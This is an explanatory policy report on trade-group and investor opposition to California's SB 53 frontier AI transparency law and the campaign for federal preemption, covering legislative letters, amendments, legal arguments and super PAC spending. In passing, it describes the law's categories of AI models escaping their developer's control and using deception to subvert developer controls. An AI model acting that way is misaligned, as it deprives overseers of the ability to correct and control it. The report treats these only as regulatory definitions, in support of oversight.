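# Industry opposition to California's SB 53 and the campaign for federal preemption

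## What SB 53 requires, what preemption means and who opposed the law

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of "frontier" AI, the industry's term for the most advanced models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states.

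Several technology trade groups opposed SB 53, and AI investors have put large sums into a campaign for lighter regulation and for federal rules that would displace state ones. Five organisations matter most here: the trade groups Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the political committee Leading the Future. This report examines what they argued and whether any of them singled out the law's protections for whistleblowers.

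Press coverage and advocates often merge three separate positions. An organisation can oppose a bill in the state legislature, favour federal preemption in general (federal law displacing state law on AI), or ask Congress to displace SB 53 in particular. None of these implies the others. Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates, supported the bill while telling legislators that it would rather see frontier AI safety handled federally than through a patchwork of state rules.

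### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt to regulate AI developers. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down, to hire outside auditors and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to provide oversight. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted his veto message in its analysis of SB 53. Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He was open to California acting alone, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

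After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to study how the state should regulate such models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, addressed transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and which developers a law should cover. It endorsed no particular bill, as SB 53's sponsors acknowledged in a letter printed by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). This allowed Wiener to present SB 53 as the report's recommendations turned into law, and the trade groups to quote the report against him.

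### What the law requires

The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This total includes affiliates' revenue, so a small frontier developer controlled by a very large company counts as large.

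Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bias, job losses and ordinary product failures fall outside the definition.

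Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they handle catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of models that it uses only internally. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but it breaks the law if it departs from its published framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

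The law also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, this is a short document giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information.

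Developers in both tiers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell law enforcement or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- tampering with, theft of or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
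- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only incidents in the deception category must be reported even if no one has been harmed. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

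A large frontier developer that fails in these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state Attorney General can sue to collect. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers. A separate part of the law, in California's Labor Code, forbids frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act.

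The Assembly committee called these requirements "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047's, partly because amendments had already removed requirements that industry disliked. The organisations that still objected in September 2025 were opposing a law mostly about disclosure.

### How SB 53 treats local and federal rules

SB 53 itself preempts some local rules. It overrides any rule that a California city, county or other local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Other local rules, such as a city ordinance on police use of facial recognition, are unaffected. The law still gives developers within California the single set of rules that the industry wants for the whole country.

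The second feature allows developers to follow a federal standard in place of California's incident reporting requirements. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is substantially equivalent to California's requirements or stricter, and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard need not require any report to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to use the federal standard, complying with that standard satisfies California's requirements, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting the conditions.

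This only partly answers the complaint about duplicate rules. The office is allowed but not required to make such a designation, and the substitution covers only incident reporting. SB 53 provides no equivalent substitution for its requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower protections.

The act also states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. California concedes little with this clause, since a state cannot override a valid federal law anyway. The severability clause matters more in practice because if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force as long as they can work without it.

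### What preemption means

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can write into a statute that states may not adopt or enforce laws on a given subject, which is called express preemption. Courts can also find preemption where the statute does not state it, for example where a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law. That requires litigation, and the outcome is hard to predict, so a company that wants certainty has reason to prefer express preemption.

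The effect of an express preemption clause depends on its wording and on any federal rules enacted with it. Congress could require frontier developers to report incidents to a federal agency and forbid states from requiring more. It could instead set a federal minimum and let states go further, in which case most of SB 53 would survive. An organisation that calls for a "federal standard" could mean either, so the phrase alone does not show that it supports preemption.

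A moratorium is a form of preemption that bars states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. Congress can pass one with or without a federal standard. A moratorium that covered SB 53 without a federal standard would free developers from the law's duties for that period without replacing them.

Preemption bills often contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the bill leaves in force. The list often includes "generally applicable" laws, which cover all industries alike, such as the rules on fraud or negligence. SB 53 would not qualify, because it applies only to developers of frontier AI models. It would probably survive a broad preemption statute only if the savings clause named its subject matter.

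A president cannot achieve the same result simply by signing an executive order, which instructs federal officials and can displace state law only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. An order can direct the Justice Department to sue California, or direct agencies to attach conditions to federal grants where the law permits. It can also tell an agency to write a regulation, which may preempt state law if Congress has given the agency that authority. Each of these takes further steps that courts can review, and SB 53 remains binding on developers in the meantime.

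### The five organisations

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that describes its politics as center-left, opposed SB 53 outright. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, founded the group, whose corporate backers at its 2021 launch included Amazon, Facebook and Google.

TechNet is a bipartisan association of technology chief executives and senior managers. Its members range from start-ups to some of the largest technology companies, and it lobbies in Washington and in state capitals. Its position on SB 53 was "oppose unless amended", meaning it opposed the bill as written and named changes that would end its opposition.

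CCIA, founded in 1972, is the oldest of the three trade groups, and its members have included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. It took the same position as TechNet and signed the same letter. Google has backed or belonged to all three groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence of broad industry opinion than agreement among three unrelated groups would be.

Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, is the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts it among the major investors in AI. The firm invests its clients' money in young technology companies, so it has a stake in a portfolio of companies, many of them far too small for SB 53 to cover.

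Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. It launched in August 2025, a few weeks before the legislature passed SB 53, with a $100 million commitment. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the PAC's first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

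Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the super PAC $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Together they gave about half of the $50.8 million reported in January 2026, so the firm and the super PAC should not count as two independent voices when they make the same argument. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman, another early donor, had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a rival network, Public First, which says it favours tighter regulation and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

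Only the trade groups appear in the legislature's records as opponents of SB 53, and the records differ. The Assembly committee's list of 11 September 2025 includes TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress. The Senate's list, verified two days earlier, includes TechNet and CCIA, without noting that their opposition was conditional, and omits Chamber of Progress. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before. Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future are on neither list, but they were not necessarily neutral, since an organisation can lobby in private or campaign in public without registering a position on a bill. Evidence of their views on SB 53 has to come from other sources.

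### Which of them are accelerationists

Critics sometimes call opponents of AI regulation "accelerationists". Marc Andreessen (2023) defined accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He treated technology as the only lasting source of economic growth and argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he had also put "e/acc", short for the effective accelerationism movement, in his Twitter handle.

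The word fits Andreessen by his own account. It also fits Andreessen Horowitz reasonably well, since the firm published the manifesto on its website and, in January 2026, reposted a discussion of it between the two founders. But the manifesto is two years older than SB 53, and we cannot tell from a general belief in speed what the firm wanted done about a particular disclosure law.

The label "accelerationist" is doubtful for Leading the Future. Some of its money comes from an avowed accelerationist, but donors can share a political goal without sharing a philosophy. In its launch statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025), the group promised to support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI", language that many ordinary business lobbies could adopt.

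The accelerationist label does not fit the trade groups. TechNet and CCIA told Wiener that they shared his goal of safe and responsible AI development, and they complained, among other things, that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers of potentially dangerous models. They may have said so for tactical reasons, but it is not an accelerationist argument. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill more firmly, but a trade group can oppose a reporting requirement on its members' behalf without believing that technology must move as fast as possible.

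## What Chamber of Progress, TechNet and CCIA told California's legislature

For the first half of 2025, SB 53 was a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. The California Chamber of Commerce, a statewide business lobby, took no position on it. After the governor's working group reported in June, Wiener added rules on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the expanded bill on 16 July, eight days after its latest amendments.

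The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted two letters opposing SB 53 in its July analysis. Chamber of Progress urged legislators to reject the bill. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote jointly, described their comments as initial views and said they expected that amendments could resolve their concerns.

By the second hearing, on 11 September, Wiener had rewritten much of the bill. The joint signatories sent a new letter. Chamber of Progress's representative only endorsed the other groups' comments, but the committee still listed the group as an outright opponent.

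### Chamber of Progress's objections

Chamber of Progress complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and lacked objective thresholds. The July bill did set numerical thresholds, of over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion. The group also quoted the words "materially likely", which do not appear in the committee's summary of the definition. Its complaint about vagueness was stronger for the phrase that does appear, "foreseeable and material risk", because someone has to judge whether a risk meets that test before any harm has happened, and experts may disagree.

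The group also considered many of the harms speculative, especially the idea of a model escaping human control. The bill required developers to describe how they tested for this. The group warned that companies could face liability or investigation over what a model might enable. Wiener told the July hearing that the bill created no new liability for harms, only penalties for breaking its own rules, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Developers also did not have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario", despite the group's claim. They could leave a model out of their safety protocol if they explained why it posed no material catastrophic risk.

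The bill let developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but required them to describe what kind of material they had removed and why. Chamber of Progress argued that even this description could reveal weaknesses to attackers or business plans to rivals. That is possible, but a developer could often describe a redaction in general terms, and the bill required only as much description as the reasons for the redaction allowed.

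Chamber of Progress said that the paperwork would burden startups. Few startups can afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, which the bill's sponsors said would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But the 8 July version had no revenue threshold, so it could have covered a well-funded startup with almost no revenue. The committee accepted that this was a problem and added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue at the July hearing.

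One of the objections did not apply to the bill. Chamber of Progress attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the 8 July version set its threshold in computing operations and did not mention cost. SB 1047 had used a $100 million training cost alongside 10^26 operations. The error suggests that the group had not fully updated its letter. It may have carried the passage over from its work on SB 1047 or from an earlier draft of SB 53, since it described the threshold as deciding who was eligible for "protections". The underlying criticism, that spending is a poor guide to danger, also applies to computing power.

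Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress told the July hearing that the group loved CalCompute but opposed the rest of SB 53. The group also warned that the bill could push AI development out of California. According to CalMatters' transcript of the second hearing, in September, Wiener answered that the law applies to companies that do business in California, so moving a laboratory elsewhere would not avoid it.

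### What TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce asked for

The joint letters were longer and asked for specific changes. They mainly asked that the bill regulate models based on their risk, not their developer's size. In July the signatories argued that a threshold based on computing power would cover large but harmless models and miss small but dangerous ones. They suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks of model capabilities, but they did not draft an alternative test.

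The signatories also wanted the bill to exempt developers from obligations for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. Many companies and researchers train existing models further, which can weaken the models' safeguards. The original developer may have no control over the modified version, particularly if it has released the model's weights publicly. The request is among the signatories' stronger points, because a company cannot investigate an incident on a system it does not run. Developers have to report an incident only once they discover it, which reduces the problem but does not settle who is responsible. The signatories were still asking for the exemption in September.

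They compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. They wanted more general descriptions, wider grounds for redaction and permission to use existing model cards in place of a new report. By September Wiener had amended the bill so that companies would send confidential summaries of their assessments of models used only internally to the Office of Emergency Services, instead of publishing the assessments on their websites. The signatories then objected that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that hackers might steal them. The bill let developers propose another reasonable schedule. It also required the office to restrict access to staff who needed the information, though that doesn't guarantee that the office can keep the files secure.

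They made three requests about enforcement:

- a "right to cure" of at least 60 days, in which a company could correct a violation before facing a penalty;
- penalties only for material failures, and not for technical errors in paperwork;
- more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports, because a company may not know all the facts by then.

The September letter also described the penalty as a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error. The bill set $1 million as the maximum and tied the amount to the severity of the violation. Companies could amend an incident report as they learned more, which partly addressed the objection to the deadline. The right to cure remained the clearest unmet request.

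Both letters also criticised the whistleblower provisions. The July letter acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against giving some companies an advantage over others.

### The DeepSeek argument

The signatories cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to show that small developers can build powerful models. They took the example from the working group's report, which they quoted accurately. The report had warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics might miss important companies. It also gave a caveat about computing power, which it said might work best as a first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

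The joint letter's argument supports a wider law. If small developers can build models capable of catastrophe, legislators could cover them by removing the revenue threshold or adding a test of what models can do. Yet most of the signatories' other requests would have narrowed the bill. At the July hearing, TechNet's Robert Boykin objected that once a company crossed the computing threshold, the bill applied to all its models, including low-risk tools. Wiener then limited the main duties to models above the computing threshold. This met Boykin's objection but also exempted smaller models from those duties, although the letter had just warned that smaller models could be more dangerous.

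The September letter overstated the gap in SB 53's coverage. Its signatories wrote that the bill covered powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue, but frontier developers below that figure still had some duties, including incident reporting.

The signatories may have sincerely wanted a law based on capabilities, but they also had tactical reasons to argue for one. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover smaller models, and he would decide whether to sign SB 53. Large companies would also benefit if smaller competitors faced the same rules. The letters do not show which reason mattered most.

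Chamber of Progress complained in a single letter that SB 53 would burden startups and that the bill's threshold might exclude smaller models with significant risks. Legislators could not fully address both complaints without a new way of identifying dangerous models. Wiener chose to protect startups, telling the September hearing that he did not want to give them the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI.

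### What changed between July and September

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main amendments in its September analysis. The table compares what the trade groups said in July with several of these amendments and one further change to the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Change by September | What the trade groups had said | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|
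| Removed independent audits, due to start in 2030 | The California Chamber of Commerce objected to them at the July hearing | Yes |
| Removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covers | The joint letter said that the legislature should keep this power | Yes |
| Merged "dangerous capabilities" into a narrower definition of catastrophic risk | The joint letter called the separate definitions confusing and too broad | Yes |
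| Cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | The joint letter asked for lighter enforcement but named no amount | Partly |
| Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million | The joint letter opposed rules based on developer size; Chamber of Progress wanted less burden on startups | Against the joint letter, in line with Chamber of Progress |
| Lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 | Neither letter asked for this | No, it widened the bill |

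The September cuts to the audits and the $10 million penalty reversed additions made during the summer. A comparison with the 8 July text alone would miss these cuts, because that version had no audit requirement and left the penalty blank. The July letters therefore could not have objected to either. The committee added the audits at the July hearing, where Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said that they would create a "cottage industry" without improving safety. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee described penalties of up to $10 million, depending on the risk of harm and on whether the developer knew of the violation.

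The committee wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is good evidence that opponents as a group influenced the bill, but it does not show which opponent secured which change. Wiener told the September hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also credited negotiations with the administration. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener needed his signature on SB 53, so the governor's staff could have obtained the same changes without any letter from a trade group. Individual companies may also have asked for them in private.

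The increase in the revenue threshold is hard to trace to a particular opponent. The committee listed it among the changes meant to satisfy opponents, but three of the most prominent opponents had asked Wiener to move away from developer size as a criterion. The increase could have been a response to Chamber of Progress's complaint about startups, or to a request from someone who never wrote to the committee.

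### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which would have to follow the law, wrote to the committee in support of the September version. It said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Anthropic published a policy on managing risks as its models improved and released detailed system cards. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

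This weakens the claim that such documents are impractical to produce, at least for large developers. The comparison is inexact because Chamber of Progress was criticising the more detailed July requirements. Anthropic also disagreed with the joint signatories about company size. It thought the bill was right to focus on large companies and exempt smaller ones, which were less likely to build powerful models.

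Anthropic's main argument was that, without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. A legal requirement would stop a company from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this, since a company that already publishes such documents spends little to comply, while its less open competitors spend more. Its letter did not mention the 60-day right to cure or responsibility for modified models.

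Other large developers were quieter. In September, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Meta has been a member of CCIA, so the association's objections do not necessarily represent the views of all its members.

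### Whether they asked for federal preemption or a veto

None of the three trade groups asked for federal preemption in their testimony at the two hearings or in the letters the committee printed. The committee cut parts of the September letter, which could have included such a request. TechNet came closest in July, when Boykin said that incident reporting "may be better suited for national coordination". His comment addressed only one part of the bill, and states can coordinate with a federal agency while keeping their own laws. Wiener later added an option for developers to follow an approved federal standard for incident reporting.

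SB 53's backers expressed the clearest support for a federal approach. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules, and Wiener told the September hearing that a single federal regulation would be ideal, but that he was not "holding [his] breath" for Congress to act.

The trade groups' silence on national rules is weak evidence of what they wanted in Washington, since California legislators cannot pass a federal law. But opponents of a state bill can cite the prospect of national rules as a reason to vote against it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) did this against SB 1047, calling for a national approach to avoid fragmented regulation. The California Chamber's joint letters with TechNet and CCIA on SB 53 did not repeat the argument.

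There is also no public record of Chamber of Progress, TechNet or CCIA asking Newsom to veto SB 53. They could have done so privately, but all three have publicly opposed other bills this way. Chamber of Progress joined a public appeal against SB 1047, which it announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*. In September 2025, TechNet (2025) requested a veto of AB 56, a bill on warning labels for social media, and CCIA (2025) led a similar request against AB 1064, a bill restricting chatbots for children.

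The only known veto request on SB 53 came from another opponent, the Consumer Technology Association (2025). It wrote to Newsom on 12 August, before the final amendments, and asked him to reject the bill if it reached him unchanged. *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions a veto request only from that association.

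After the legislature passed the bill, CCIA repeated its objections about small developers and modified models in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025). Chamber of Progress was harsher after Newsom signed it, condemning "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship, IAPP reported. In July, the group had proposed a different state approach, writing in a critique quoted by CBS News that California "should pursue standards based on empirical risk and measurable harm".

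On 13 October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, CCIA (2025) said it remained concerned about the combined effect of SB 53 and AB 853, another technology bill he had signed. It urged him to veto AB 1064 and SB 771, but did not call on Congress to override SB 53.

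## How Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and the trade groups argued for one federal standard

Congress debated and rejected a ban on state AI laws before California's legislature passed SB 53. Supporters of preemption have kept pursuing it since then in several ways.

### The attempts at preemption

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to that year's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California's legislature did not pass SB 53 until more than two months later, so the moratorium was not a response to the law's final text.

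Later that year supporters tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the effort was unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the bill without the moratorium.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked White House officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. A draft of the order that leaked in November had attacked SB 53, California's new disclosure law, but the signed version did not mention it and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination instead.

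On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would cover most of SB 53 without naming it. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced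 AI.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of any model it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how much of SB 53 would survive.

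Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and SB 53 remained in force. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so a preemption bill will need their support from January. Trahan and Klobuchar have shown that some Democrats will consider one if it also imposes federal duties on developers. A moratorium on state laws with no federal replacement now looks much harder to pass.

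California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also went to court, suing OpenAI on 15 November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Preemption might not end a case like this, because states usually bring claims of misleading the public under general consumer protection law, which even Andreessen Horowitz wants to leave to them.

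### Andreessen Horowitz's proposals

After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that the law included some thoughtful provisions for startups, but he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. He argued that its biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead in governing a national market. He wanted the federal government to lead, but he did not ask Congress to override SB 53 specifically.

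Andreessen Horowitz's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in late 2025, proposes that Congress regulate the development of models and that states police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination. States would also keep their tort law, which lets injured people sue. The roadmap does not name SB 53, but a statute that followed this division would displace most of that law, which mainly regulates development.

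The federal replacement would be much thinner. a16z suggested that developers of powerful base models disclose:

- who built the model;
- when they released it and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses and the types of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
- its licence or terms of service.

This closely resembles the short transparency report that SB 53 requires of smaller frontier developers, so the firm accepts a version of the law's lightest duty. Its list leaves out the published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and incident reports that the law also requires. For catastrophic risks, the roadmap suggests that a federal office test and benchmark dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. That could produce better evidence than a company's own account of its safety work, but the roadmap does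 not say that developers would have to submit their models.

### The Commerce Clause argument

Andreessen Horowitz also argues that the Constitution limits state AI laws even if Congress never acts. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under one test, courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Under another, a state may not regulate conduct wholly outside its borders.

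The main obstacle to the argument is a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, and the Court upheld the ban even though it affected farmers across the country. Farmers could change their methods, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argued for Andreessen Horowitz that an AI developer cannot reliably keep its model out of one state, especially if anyone can download it. Nor can it write a safety protocol that covers only one state's share of the risk. Many AI products are free, so a developer may have no price to raise to cover compliance costs. They also doubted that protocols and disclosures make anyone safer, since a malicious company could complete the paperwork and still release a harmful product.

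They published this on 2 September 2025, before SB 53 passed, and took their examples from New York, Colorado and another California bill. The firm turned to SB 53 a few months later, when Perault interviewed three appellate lawyers for a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. Perault pointed out that SB 53 is not expressly limited to models developed or deployed in California. One of the lawyers, William Jay, objected to state laws that stop a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with the state. But he conceded that this might not seem very burdensome, and might not be a "huge obstacle" if a court only weighed burdens against benefits. Another, Allon Kedem, noted that courts may read a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only products used or sold within the state.

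On this reasoning, the claim of excessive burden looks weak against SB 53. The claim about out-of-state conduct is stronger but unsettled. Kedem and the third lawyer, Paul Mezzina, both said it was unclear how much of that principle still applies after the pork case. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, which is less demanding than requiring it to get a state's permission.

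The firm has since argued that courts are badly placed to do this weighing. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) says that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". That is a fair criticism of the test, but it also weakens the firm's own case, because if nobody has good data on costs and benefits, Andreessen Horowitz cannot show that the costs are excessive.

### Whether SB 53 favours large firms

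Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", its name for startups and small developers. It argues that large companies can afford to comply, while a startup without a lawyer cannot. Perault and Ramaswamy cited a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

The comparison fits SB 53 poorly because Europe's privacy law applies to businesses of every size, while SB 53's computing threshold excludes almost every startup. The few startups that cross it have lighter duties than developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the direct costs fall mainly on large firms.

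The argument has better versions. A legislature can later lower the computing threshold, and more small companies will cross it as training at this scale becomes cheaper. Other states might also copy SB 53's duties without its exemptions. McCune's worry about precedent fits this concern better than the claim that SB 53 itself burdens startups, and he acknowledged that the law made some allowance for them.

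### Leading the Future's campaign

The super PAC Leading the Future has asked for preemption more openly than Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the super PAC set up an advocacy arm, Build American AI, to run policy ads. A month later the network began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors.

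Four people supplied about 93 percent of the money in the Leading the Future super PAC network. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election filings, puts the network's total at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) reported receipts of $25.2 million, all but about $200,000 of it from Andreessen and Horowitz.

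By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $37.6 million on 50 races, mostly supporting candidates. It spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, essentially all of it against Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. As a state assembly member, Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53. The first advertisement against him said that his law would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to The Hill (reposted by Spiegelstuff, 2026). Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesman, told The Hill that a pro-innovation policy "could best be done through a national framework".

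Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, although the rival network Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had shown that writing a state AI law could draw millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but it did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation.

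The network did worse in November. It had spent roughly $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, it had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in a House primary, but she lost the general election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of its other general election money went to candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway.

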